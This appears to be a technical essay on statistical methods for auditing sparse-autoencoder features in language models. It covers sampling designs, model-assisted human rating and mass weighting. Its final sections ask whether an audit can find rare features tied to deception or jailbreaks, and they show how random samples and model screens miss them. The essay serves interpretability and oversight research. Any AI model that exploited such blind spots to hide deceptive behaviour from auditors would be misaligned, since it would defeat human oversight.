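The best probability of choosing a feature for human rating is higher where the model is more likely to be wrong. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is proportional to the square root of the model's chance of error. Suppose the model has low confidence on a fifth of the features and is wrong on 35% of those, but on only 3.75% of the rest, so it agrees with humans 90% of the time overall. The low-confidence fifth should get 43% of the human ratings. Combined with the model's ratings, 200 human ratings then give about the same precision as 560 human ratings alone, compared with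 420 if every feature had the same chance of being chosen.

A single rating that the model gets confidently wrong can change the estimate substantially, because a feature with a tiny $\pi_i$ gets a very large weight if it enters the subset. Auditors should therefore set a minimum probability for every feature.

### When human ratings are noisy too

The calculations so far treat human verdicts as the truth. But in the variance components example, real differences between features contributed only .040 of the .110 variance in one rater's scores. Suppose the model's scores have the same variance components and are just as strongly related to the features.

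If the person and the model see different passages, the correlation between their scores is only .040/.110, or .36. Even with the best $\lambda$, combining 200 human ratings with the model's ratings gives an estimate only as precise as 230 human ratings alone. If both see the same passages, the passages' difficulty affects both scores, so the correlation rises to .64 and the combined estimate is as precise as 336 human ratings. Auditors should therefore show people the passages that the model rated, which requires no extra ratings. They must pick those passages in the same way for every feature, or the gap between human and model scores will not represent the whole dictionary.

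Adding model ratings does not remove the human raters' bias. If one person supplies all 200 ratings, the method corrects the model to match that person, and the rater variance of .002 remains. With shared passages, the standard error falls only from .050 to .048. If six people each rate a different random part of the subset, it falls from .030 to .026. Recruiting more people can therefore reduce the standard error more than adding a model does.

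### Noisy crowdworkers and rare concepts

Active sampling can be used to choose stimuli as well as features. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) uses it to evaluate explanations of neurons in vision models. Each explanation's score is the correlation, over 50,000 images, between the neuron's activation and whether the image shows the concept in the explanation. Having three crowdworkers label every image would cost about $600 per explanation. A small random sample is cheaper but may not contain any images of a rare concept.

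They therefore use SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess which images show the concept. An image's chance of selection is mostly proportional to

$$|\bar a_i\, \bar c_i|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c_i$ is SigLIP's guess, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The remaining 20% of the probability is spread evenly over all images, which sets a minimum. Each label then gets a weight that corrects for its image's chance of selection, so a bad guess from SigLIP makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

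The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognizes a neuron's concept. According to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, with 180 images the average relative error fell from 68% to 9% for neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognized almost perfectly, but only from 27.1% to 26.8% where its recognition was close to chance.

The crowdworkers also got about 23% of labels wrong. With three raters and a majority vote, 13% of the images without a concept would still be marked as showing it, so for a concept that appears in 1% of images, false positives would far outnumber correct detections. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the concept is present. Suppose this probability is 5% before anyone rates the image. It rises to only 15% if two of three raters say yes and to 66% if all three do, whereas a majority vote would treat the concept as certainly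 present in both cases.

Oikarinen and colleagues report that choosing the images this way cuts the number needed by a factor of about 13, and that pooling cuts the ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together, the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 40 in a simulation that took ImageNet's labels as the truth and flipped 23% of them at random. Using both was again the most accurate approach in a test with real crowdworkers, which covered ten neurons, with 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image.

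The original 2025 version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reported larger savings, by factors of 30 and 5 for a total of 150. It measured a 13% rater error in a test with five neurons, and chose 90 images and two raters per image for its main study. The published version doubled the number of test neurons, found the higher error rate and chose 180 images and three raters. Both designs depended on an error rate measured on five or ten neurons, which is a rough estimate.

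The main study covered 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs and cost $2,160. It had no true labels to check against, and there are two reasons to think it was less accurate than the tests suggest. First, the 2025 version describes choosing test neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, and the published version's test also favoured less ambiguous ones, according to its supplement. Second, the crowdworkers' agreement above chance, where 1 is perfect, was .395 in the test but only .274 and .191 for the two models in the main study. Three of the paper's authors reached .774 on the test neurons, so better raters would help.

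Pooling can also bring back the bias that the weights avoid. One way to pool the ratings is to use SigLIP's guess as the starting probability in Bayes' rule. For one of the two models, this raised the average score of the best explanation method, which had used SigLIP to write its explanations, from .10 to .25. The method's lead over the runner-up on that model was not significant with a neutral starting probability ($p = .43$), but it was with SigLIP's guesses ($p = .004$). A difference estimator would have used the human labels to correct SigLIP instead of mixing the two.

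### Can a model replace the human raters?

In the crowdworker test, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore recommends automated evaluation for anyone who can afford fewer than 100 human ratings per neuron, a mix of automated and human ratings up to about 1,000, and human ratings alone beyond that. The advice is sensible for common objects in photographs, which SigLIP recognizes well, but the evidence is weaker for explanations of language-model features.

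In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call GPT-5 mini a suitable proxy for human raters because it matched three people on 97.3% of predictions, in addition to the correlation of .74 mentioned earlier. Each person made 450 predictions about whether each of 30 features would fire on 15 passages, and GPT-5 mini gave a different answer on only about 12 of them. The correlation instead compares the scores of whole features. One changed answer moves a feature's score by 6.7 points, so when most features have similar scores, a dozen changed answers can reorder many of them.

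The correlation also varied from .63 to .86 across the three people. Even for a single person, a correlation of .74 measured on 30 features would have a 95% interval of about .52 to .87. If the correlation is in fact .74, combining 200 human ratings with the model's ratings would give an estimate as precise as 442 human ratings alone. This is a strong reason to use the model alongside people, but not to use it alone.

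Neither figure shows whether GPT-5 mini is too generous on average. Its average bias can't exceed the share of verdicts that differ, so in this study it is at most 2.7 points, which would be good enough for many audits. But the average scores of Jin and colleagues' method and the standard one it builds on differ by only 0.3 points, so their order could reverse if GPT-5 mini's bias differed slightly between the two methods.

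The other check is in *From Input to Output*, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether an explanation correctly connects what activates a feature with its effect on the output. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched one researcher's on 38 of 40 features and another's on 37. The two researchers agreed with each other on 37, so the model did as well as a second human expert would have. The model's ratings had rank correlations of .81 and .78 with theirs.

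Forty features are still too few to measure the agreement rate precisely, since the 95% interval for 38 out of 40 runs from about 83% to 99%. The sample was also deliberately spread over low, middle and high scores. This tends to raise a correlation, and it means the agreement rate applies to that mixture and not to a random feature. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on only 80.4% of the same kind of verdict in the full set of 250 features. If the first researcher agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 95% of that set too, GPT-5.6 Sol would disagree with the researcher on at least 14.6% of features, so checking one model against a person gives little evidence about another model.

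High agreement can coexist with a biased total because the total depends on the direction of the errors. Consider 1,000 features, 700 of them interpretable by human judgment, and three models that each agree with people on 900:

| Model | False passes | False fails | Share it passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 50 | 70% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| C | 0 | 100 | 60% |

A validation study should therefore report both kinds of error, or at least the average gap with its standard error. It should apply the correction whether or not the gap is statistically significant. With 200 human ratings and 90% agreement, the gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a significance test would miss a 4-point bias more than half the time.

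Agreement between the model and people also needs to be weighted the same way as the quantity being estimated. In the stratified example, the model agrees with people on 94% of all features, but on only 83% when features are weighted by activation mass, because it is wrong most often on dense features. If all its errors on dense features were false passes and its other errors cancelled out, the estimated share of features that pass would be 0.3 points too high, and the estimated share of activation mass on passing features would be 12 points too high.

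## When a few uninterpretable features carry most of the weight

In the illustration with 20,000 features, 4,480 are uninterpretable. Of these, the 140 dense features account for 28% of the dictionary's activation mass, while the 3,200 rare ones account for 3%.

A dictionary can have a few features with very large weights and a few with very poor scores. The two do the most damage when they are the same features, because the gap between the mass share and the feature share is a covariance:

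$$\theta_{\text{mass}} - \theta_{\text{feature}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i}{\bar a} - 1\right)\left(y_i - \theta_{\text{feature}}\right)$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average mass of a feature. If heavy features were as interpretable as light ones, the sum would be zero, and a sample that happened to contain no heavy features would still be right on average. In the illustration the sum is −22 points, so a sample without heavy features greatly overestimates interpretability.

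### How unequal the weights are

In training their 2024 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues tried to limit features that fire on more than a tenth of tokens to less than 2% of the dictionary, because they expected such features to be uninterpretable. They were also satisfied if about 10% of features never fired in 100,000 tokens.

Dense features can dominate even if they make up no more than 2% of the dictionary. Firing frequencies add up to the average number of features active on a token, which was 50. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, 500 features (1.5%) that each fire on a tenth of tokens could therefore supply every activation. He et al. judged about 10% of features uninterpretable, based on random samples of 128 per autoencoder. Even if 2% of features were dense, such a sample would contain only two or three of them on average.

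Zhang and Wang measured the imbalance in more than 600 autoencoders in October 2026. Typically only 0.02 to 0.04% of features fired on over 90% of inputs, but in one autoencoder for Pythia the share was 10.18%. Activation mass was concentrated almost everywhere, and the illustration turns out to be milder than the median autoencoder:

| Share of activation mass | Features needed, median autoencoder | Features needed, illustration |
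| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 75% | 11.8% | 15.8% |
| 90% | 26.6% | 46.7% |

How concentrated the mass is depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. The median share of features needed for 90% of the mass was 14% for Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested parts of the dictionary to work on their own, and 57% for Gated ones. Zhang and Wang found that the sparser an ordinary autoencoder was (the fewer active features it allowed), the larger the share of activity that came from its ten most frequent features.

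Weights based on squared activations are even more unequal. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, weight each feature by its energy, the average of its squared activation. In their dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 features for three small language models, between 2 and 16 features held about half of the energy. Many of these fired on punctuation and function words. If an audit used energy weights, the ratings of those few features would determine about half of its result.

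Artificial data can have the same kind of inequality. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features whose firing probabilities follow a Zipf distribution, falling as a power of rank from 40% to 0.05%. The hundredth feature fires about a tenth as often as the first. Because the true features are known, auditors could use such data to test how often their confidence intervals contain the right answer before using them on a real dictionary.

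### Two hundred ratings with the precision of twelve

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted features that would give about the same precision as the weighted sample. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's approximation for a simple random sample of $n$ features is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + CV^2}, \qquad 1 + CV^2 = \frac{N\sum_i a_i^2}{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}$$

where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the masses divided by their average. In the illustration, $1 + CV^2$ is 17.1, and the 200 dense features contribute 16.0 of that. A simple random sample of 200 features therefore has an effective size of 200/17.1, or about 12.

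A simple random sample estimates the mass share with a standard error of about .15, compared with .032 for the stratified sample of the same size (before the finite-population correction). With the correction applied to both, a simple random sample would need about 4,400 ratings to match the stratified one.

A standard error of .15 would be merely disappointing if auditors could rely on it, but they have to estimate it from the same sample. With simple random sampling, the usual estimate is

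$$\widehat{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i} a_i^2\,(y_i - \hat\theta)^2}}{\sum_{i} a_i}$$

with both sums over the sampled features. Nearly 95% of the true variance comes from dense features, and the sample contains only two of them on average. It contains none at all with a probability of about 13%. The table shows some of the possible results, assuming that the medium and rare features turn up in their expected proportions.

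| Dense features in the sample | Chance | Estimate | Reported standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13% | 72% | 6 points | 61–84% |
| One, interpretable | 8% | 79% | 7 points | 66–93% |
| One, uninterpretable | 19% | 54% | 14 points | 26–82% |
| Two, one of them interpretable | 11% | 64% | 15 points | 34–93% |
| Two, both uninterpretable | 13% | 44% | 13 points | 18–69% |

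The true value is 55.5%, so the two narrowest intervals miss it. When a sample contains no uninterpretable dense feature, its estimate is too high, and its interval is too narrow because the sample lacks the variation that would have widened it. Over all possible samples, only about three-quarters of these "95%" intervals contain the true value, and most of the rest lie above it. An auditor who drew several samples and published the one with the narrowest interval would tend to publish one of the least accurate estimates.

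Auditors won't get a warning from computing the effective sample size on the sampled features either. It is about 12 for a sample with two dense features but 66 for a sample with none. Auditors should compute it from the masses of the whole dictionary, which they already have.

### A coverage experiment with rare documents

Suvorikova and colleagues tested this kind of failure with documents instead of features. They estimated how the energy of one autoencoder's features corresponds to that of another's, and computed confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed documents many times and measures how much the estimates vary. On well-behaved artificial data, the 95% interval for each of four quantities contained the true value in 94.5 to 95.5% of trials.

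They then gave one type of document a large effect on the estimates and a probability of only 0.5%. The intervals now did much worse:

| Documents per sample | Trials in which all four intervals were right |
| --- | --- |
| 64 | 27.5% |
| 256 | 72% |
| 1,024 | 92.5% |
| 4,096 | 93.5% |

With 64 documents, 145 of the 200 samples did not include the rare type. The intervals failed in all 145 of those samples and succeeded in the other 55. With 256 documents, the chance of missing the rare type is 0.995²⁵⁶, or 28%, which is also the observed failure rate.

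Resampling can't help because a document that is absent from the sample is absent from every resample. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with a small example. One autoencoder has a single feature and the other has two. All three have an activation of 1 on every ordinary document, but on a rare type with probability $p$, the last feature has an activation of $1 + M$. The share of energy that belongs to the first of the two features is

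$$\theta = \frac{1}{2 + p(2M + M^2)}$$

With $p = .005$ and $M = 20$, this is .24. If a sample misses the rare type, the estimate is exactly .5 in that sample and in every resample, so the interval has zero width at .5, which is the wrong value.

The experiment also matters for the weights in a feature audit. Auditors can compute each $a_i$ exactly if the mass share refers to a stated corpus. But if it refers to text in general, the corpus is only a sample, and a feature that fires very strongly on one document in a thousand may seem to have almost no mass.

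### Rating every heavy feature

For a stated corpus, auditors know every feature's weight before they rate any features, so they can put the heaviest ones in a certainty stratum and rate all of them. This stratum has no feature-sampling error, however much its features differ.

In the illustration, this means rating all 200 dense features and 200 others. Neyman's allocation divides the others into about 155 medium and 45 rare features, and the error comes only from these:

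$$SE \approx \frac{.45 \times .458 + .15 \times .40}{\sqrt{200}} = .019$$

This takes 400 ratings instead of 200. Rating every dense feature is slightly less precise than the best allocation of 400 ratings, which would leave out 37 of the dense features and lower the standard error to .018. But it guarantees that the sample includes all the heavy features, and it gives the auditors a complete list of verdicts on the features that matter most, which other people can check.

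Real dictionaries usually strengthen the case, because dense features differ in mass. The ten most frequent features in Zhang and Wang's median autoencoder averaged 0.78% of the activation each, and a mass-proportional sample of 200 already has to include any feature above 0.5%. Sorting the features by mass and plotting the cumulative total is a quick way to see how many more to include.

A feature's score can contain error when it comes from a single rating. Errors from different passages largely average out over 200 dense features, but a rater who misjudges dense features as a class skews scores that carry 40% of the total weight. If there is money for second ratings, the certainty stratum is a good place to spend it.

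### Monetary-unit sampling

Financial auditors have dealt with the same problem for decades. A company may have 20,000 invoices, a few of which account for much of the money, and the auditors want to estimate how much the total is overstated. In monetary-unit sampling, they draw individual dollars instead of invoices and examine the whole invoice to which each selected dollar belongs. An invoice's chance of selection rises in proportion to its recorded value, and an invoice larger than the sampling interval is certain to be selected. The mass-proportional sampling described earlier is the same method with activation mass in place of recorded value, and auditors have long used confidence bounds designed for it.

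The bounds use the fact that an invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded value. Each examined invoice has a taint between 0 and 1, which is the overstated fraction of its value. For a feature, the taint would be 1 minus its interpretability score. The Stringer bound, which the accountant Kenneth Stringer introduced in 1963, sorts the taints from largest to smallest, $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge \dots$, and computes

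$$U = p_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j - p_{j-1})\,z_j$$

where $k$ is the number of nonzero taints and $p_j$ is the exact upper confidence limit for a proportion when $j$ of the $n$ draws are errors. The first term allows for errors that the sample missed, even if it found none. With 60 draws and no uninterpretable features, the 95% bound on uninterpretable mass is $1 - .05^{1/60}$, or 4.9%. The usual formula would give a standard error of zero.

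When every verdict is yes or no, all the nonzero taints are 1 and the sum reduces to $p_k$. Suppose 200 mass-proportional draws from the illustration include 89 uninterpretable features, the expected number. The upper bound on uninterpretable mass is then about 51%, so the auditors can claim with 95% confidence that interpretable features have at least 49% of the mass. For intermediate taints, no one has proved in general that the Stringer bound holds for finite samples, but in simulations it has usually been more conservative than necessary.

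To support a claim such as "at least half of the activation mass is interpretable", an auditor needs this kind of one-sided bound more than a standard error. The bound accounts only for error from sampling features and assumes the ratings are correct.

### Why robust averages don't help

Trimming, another standard method for data with extreme values, drops the most extreme observations. If auditors drop the dense features, the mass share among the rest is .435/.60, or 72.5%. They can estimate that share precisely, but it describes a different population. Capping the weights, also a standard method, has nearly the same effect. If no feature may count for more than a medium one, the share is 70.9%.

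Median-of-means divides the sample into groups, computes the estimate for each, and takes the median. It is meant to estimate the ordinary average, and it works well when every group is large enough to contain its share of the extreme values. But if 200 features are split into ten groups of 20, each group has an 82% chance of containing no dense feature. The median will almost always come from such a group and will usually be a little over 70%. The method treats the groups with dense features as outliers, although the audit needs the information in them.

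Trimming is reasonable when the extreme values are mistakes, such as a mass inflated by padding tokens that the auditors never meant to include. In that case, the auditors should correct the corpus and report the correction.

No cleverer average can solve the problem in general, because of a theorem that R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage published in 1956. If the possible distributions include all those with a finite mean, no useful confidence interval for the mean exists. We can take any distribution $F$ and mix in a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ of an enormous value, chosen so that the mean moves to an arbitrary number $m$. A sample of size $n$ contains none of the enormous values with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is as close to 1 as we like if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The two distributions then produce practically the same samples, so an interval with 95% coverage under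 the mixture must also contain $m$ in about 95% of samples from $F$. Since $m$ was arbitrary, the interval has to contain practically every number.

The theorem doesn't apply to an audit of the mass share, because each score lies between 0 and 1 and the auditors know every weight. An unseen feature therefore can't contribute more than its recorded mass. If auditors don't know the weights and can't put a limit on them, they no longer have this bound.

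### Weights based on causal effects

The effect share is harder to estimate because no feature's effect is known until someone has run the model without it. Testing 20,000 features on 1,000 passages each takes 20 million altered runs. If auditors measure effects only for the features they rate, they can't tell whether they have missed one with an enormous effect.

Suvorikova and colleagues define a first-order approximation of a feature's effect that takes little compute. It multiplies the feature's activation and direction by the gradient of the model's output. Auditors could rank every feature in the dictionary by this approximation, measure the exact effects of the highest-ranked features, and sample the rest. The approximation may be poor for features whose removal changes the activations a lot, and these features have the largest weights.

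Errors in the weights also affect the answer directly. If the dense features in the illustration had 50% of the total effect and auditors estimated 40%, the estimated effect share would be about 4 points too high, even with perfect ratings.

A more serious difficulty is that a large measured effect may not mean that the model relies on the feature. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few activations are far larger than all the others. These massive activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction. An autoencoder can reproduce that direction with one aligned feature, or with several partly aligned ones whose other components cancel out. TopK training does not favor the first solution, and Delisle and Tan found that different training runs built the direction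 from different sets of features, which they call tiles.

Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, or about 1% of its live features. The tiles' share of the total effect was between 2 and 66 times their share of the dictionary. Removing a tile breaks the cancellation, so the damage comes mostly from components that the other tiles had been cancelling. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a feature's contribution that lies outside the dominant direction, this caused 88 to 100% of the original damage in the four models they tested.

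In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The features with the largest effects also had matches less often than random ones in seven of the ten models. This weakens the earlier expectation, based on the work of Gerasimov and colleagues, that the effect share should vary little between runs. Across the whole dictionary, features with larger effects still tended to be slightly more stable, but the exceptions were the features with the very largest effects, which carry most of the weight.

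The problem does not affect every model. In two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for 70 to 78% of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred. The problem also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. Adding a penalty on the size of activations to a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2 raised the share of top features that recurred from 6% to 95% and hardly changed the reconstruction.

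Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. With this change, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. For an existing dictionary, they exclude features aligned with that direction from the ranking. An auditor could instead put these features in their own stratum and measure the effect of removing them all together, so that effects caused only by the cancellation are not counted.

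The dominant direction also distorts reconstruction figures. An autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Auditors who report reconstruction error should give both numbers.

### Are dense features uninterpretable?

The illustration assumes that only 30% of dense features are interpretable. Whether that is too pessimistic is a matter of dispute.

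*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes an experiment on a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder. The researchers removed the part of the activations that its dense features represent, then trained a new autoencoder on the rest. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features. Removing the part represented by an equal number of other features did not have this effect, so dense features are unlikely to be accidents of training.

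Many of these features also form pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A rater who sees only one feature in a pair may find its behaviour puzzling.

A feature can have a function and still get a low interpretability score. Some dense features in a late layer raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. For one of them, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with R. A rater can explain the feature at once from this list, but probably not from only the passages on which it fires. Another group of dense features has activation patterns that are hard to interpret and lies in directions that hardly affect which token the model predicts, but at least one pair in this group closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the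 next token.

A third group of features seems to stand for different ideas in different texts. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one of two paired features, and a language model judged which feature's example passages the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that worked best, it rated only 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. These features would fail a rubric that requires one fixed meaning, but might pass one that accepts "tracks the current topic".

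Zhang and Wang's survey provides evidence on the other side, since dominant features scored slightly lower than others, even among features with similar firing frequencies. The dominant group is clearly mixed, though, because its highest-scoring features had simple explanations, such as commas that separate items in a list.

Delisle and Tan's tiles are a stronger reason for doubt because the choice of tiles differs from run to run. But tiles and dense features are not the same group. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tiles fire almost only at the start of a text.

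These findings are compatible if dense features resemble the unstable features studied by Gerasimov and colleagues, which described a real structure in partly arbitrary pieces. A pair or larger group of such features may then be easier to explain than any one of its members. Auditors who rate groups should choose them before seeing the scores and give each group the combined mass of its members.

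Some scoring methods also fail on the densest features. Detection needs passages on which the feature does not fire, and a feature that is nearly always active may have none. If the software skips such features, the audit leaves out some of those with the most mass without anyone deciding to exclude them. In the illustration, 20 unscored dense features would have 4% of the mass, so the mass share could be anywhere in a range 4 percentage points wide, even with no other error.

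If 70% of the dense features count as interpretable instead of 30%, the mass share becomes

$$0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.70 + 0.15 \times 0.80 = 0.715$$

or 71.5% instead of 55.5%. The feature share rises only from 77.6% to 78.0%. The change of 16 points in the mass share is more than eight times the standard error of the design with 400 ratings, and it can come entirely from the rubric. Auditors should therefore publish the rubric and the verdicts on the dense features. If they also rate those features a second time, with their effects on the output in view, they can report the mass share under both definitions.

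## What a sample can show about rare features

The feature that auditors most want to find may have almost no activation mass. A feature that fires only when the model is about to deceive a user could be active on one token in ten million, too few to affect any average. The audit then has to answer the existence question, and a tempting argument goes like this:

1. We drew 200 features at random from the dictionary.
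2. Our rater would recognise a dangerous feature.
3. The rater found none among the 200.
4. So the dictionary contains none.
5. If the model had a dangerous property, the dictionary would have a feature for it.
6. So the model has no dangerous property.

Generalizing from the sample to the whole dictionary fails even with a perfect rater. Rating more features can fix this with more work, but it can't show that every dangerous property has its own feature. Dangerous features are also hard to identify. A model that can follow a crime novel probably represents deception somewhere, so a feature that fires on lies may be harmless. The rater has to judge how the model uses the feature, which is harder than recognizing its topic.

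### The rule of three

Suppose a share $p$ of the features is dangerous. One random draw misses them with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = .05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - .05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because $\ln .05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 200 features, the exact bound is 1.49% and the rule gives 1.5%. In a dictionary of 20,000 features, up to about 300 could therefore be dangerous.

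Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations without a death that the risk of death was not necessarily zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a contrast agent for X-rays that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. If none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a serious reaction, the upper bound on its reaction rate is 1.8%, so it could still be twelve times as risky as the old one.

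The figure of 300 is an upper bound, and most auditors would expect far fewer dangerous features. A Bayesian analysis can include that expectation as a prior, but when the sample contains no dangerous features, the result depends heavily on which prior is used. Winkler and colleagues show that after 20 observations with no occurrences, priors that statisticians commonly call noninformative give upper bounds on the rate from nearly zero to 13%. They recommend using a prior that reflects what the analyst actually believed before seeing the data.

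### How many ratings it takes

Veterinary epidemiologists face the same problem when a country has to show that its herds are free of a disease. Most such surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, assumptions that Cameron and Baldock (1998) call "virtually always invalid" in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*.

Let the dictionary have $N$ features, $d$ of them dangerous, and let $q$ be the chance that a rater recognises a dangerous feature on seeing it. Each dangerous feature enters a random sample of $n$ with probability $n/N$, so the rater finds it with probability $qn/N$. The chance of finding none is approximately

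$$\left(1 - \frac{qn}{N}\right)^d$$

Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives this approximation and solves it for the sample size. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditors need

$$n = \frac{N}{q}\left(1 - .05^{1/d}\right)$$

For 20,000 features:

| Dangerous features in the dictionary | Chance that 200 ratings find one | Ratings for a 95% chance | Ratings if the rater recognises 80% |
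| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 19,000 | Impossible |
| 5 | 5% | 9,000 | 11,300 |
| 20 | 18% | 2,800 | 3,500 |
| 100 | 63% | 590 | 740 |
| 300 | 95% | 200 | 250 |

If a dictionary contains five dangerous features, a random sample of 200 features will miss all of them 95% of the time. Someone who thought the dictionary was equally likely to contain five or none should therefore raise the probability of "none" only from 50% to 51% after rating 200 features and finding none dangerous. If there is a single dangerous feature and the rater recognizes such features 80% of the time, even rating the whole dictionary gives an 80% chance of finding it, short of 95%.

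A sample designed to estimate the mass share does even worse if the dangerous features fire rarely. The allocation of 81 dense, 92 medium and 27 rare features has less than a 1% chance of including any of five dangerous rare ones. A feature that responds only to a trigger phrase absent from the corpus would count as dead, so it would never be on the list auditors sample from.

### Would a rater recognise it?

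The 80% is invented, and the true figure could be much lower. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes the features that ranked highest in a method for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The top feature fires on text about free speech and freedom of assembly, which seems relevant. The next has no discernible pattern. Another seemed to be about musicians, but on closer inspection many of its passages mention harm or dangerous behaviour. A rater looking for danger could easily have missed the last two.

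Sometimes it takes experiments, not just reading passages, to learn what a feature does. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code. It didn't fire on typos in English, but it did fire on other errors in code, such as division by zero. When they forced its activation to a large negative value, the model predicted the output of buggy code as if the bug weren't there.

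The quality of the explanations also matters. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models as explainers. With DeepSeek-R1, 80% of the explanations had a simulation score above 0.2, compared with 43% with QwQ-32B.

Auditors can estimate $q$ by testing the rater on features already known to be dangerous, but they will have few of those, so the estimate will be uncertain. *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2025) allows for this uncertainty by giving the test's sensitivity a probability distribution instead of a single value. If the 80% estimate comes from recognising eight of ten known cases, the required sample for five dangerous features rises from 11,300 to about 11,800.

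That increase is small, and I think it understates the problem, because the ten known cases may not resemble the unknown ones. The rater's misses may also be correlated. If the rater has an independent 80% chance of recognising each of five features, it will miss all five only 0.03% of the time when it rates the whole dictionary. If all five look harmless for the same reason, so that the rater recognises either all or none of them, it will miss all five 20% of the time.

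### Searching instead of sampling

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare features, so auditors may reasonably prefer a targeted search. *SAFER* (2025) selects the features whose activation differs most between the preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset, then has GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety. Weng and colleagues wrote pairs of queries that differ only in whether a harmful concept is present, and kept the features that fired mainly on the harmful versions.

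A search of this kind can settle the existence question with a single find. A search that finds nothing doesn't bound what remains, because nobody knows the chance that it would have picked out a dangerous feature. Weng and colleagues' results show how badly "nothing found" can mislead. They trained several autoencoders on the same part of one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, varying how many features could be active at once:

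| Active features allowed | Safety-related features found |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

The autoencoder with no safety-related features also had by far the best reconstruction. An auditor who had only that autoencoder might have concluded that the layer represents nothing about violence or terrorism.

Sergeant's formulas for risk-based surveillance can give the probability that a targeted search finds a dangerous feature, but only by assuming how much more likely the targeted features are to be dangerous. Suppose five dangerous features exist and the auditors rate the 1,000 most suspicious features with a perfect rater. They have a 97% chance of finding at least one dangerous feature if a suspicious feature is 20 times as likely to be dangerous as any other, but only a 23% chance if it is no more likely.

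Another approach is to have a language model screen every feature and let people check the ones it flags. Say the model catches 90% of dangerous features and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, leaving people about 200 features to check. If they recognise 80% of the dangerous features among these, the two steps together catch 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of all dangerous features. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, written for animal-disease surveys in the United States, warns that confirmation steps remove false alarms but also lose some true cases.

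Even so, the process has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one of five dangerous features, compared with 4% if the same people rate 200 random ones. Its chance of finding all five is only 19%. These figures assume that the misses are independent and that the 90% is right, and the 90% is hard to check for a kind of danger nobody has seen yet. Olah (2023) also questions, in *Interpretability Dreams*, whether one should trust a model used to audit AI.

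A random sample of the features that the screen passed would probably show if it had missed hundreds of dangerous ones, but it can't rule out that the screen missed three. Suppose people rate 200 of the roughly 19,800 passed features and find none dangerous. By the rule of three again, the screen may have missed up to about 295. If it correctly flagged five, its true catch rate could be as low as 5 in 300.

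To bound the miss rate, auditors have to run the screen on features they know to be dangerous, such as those from models trained to misbehave. If the screen flags all 60 features in a random sample from a larger set of such features, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%, but only for dangers of the same sort.

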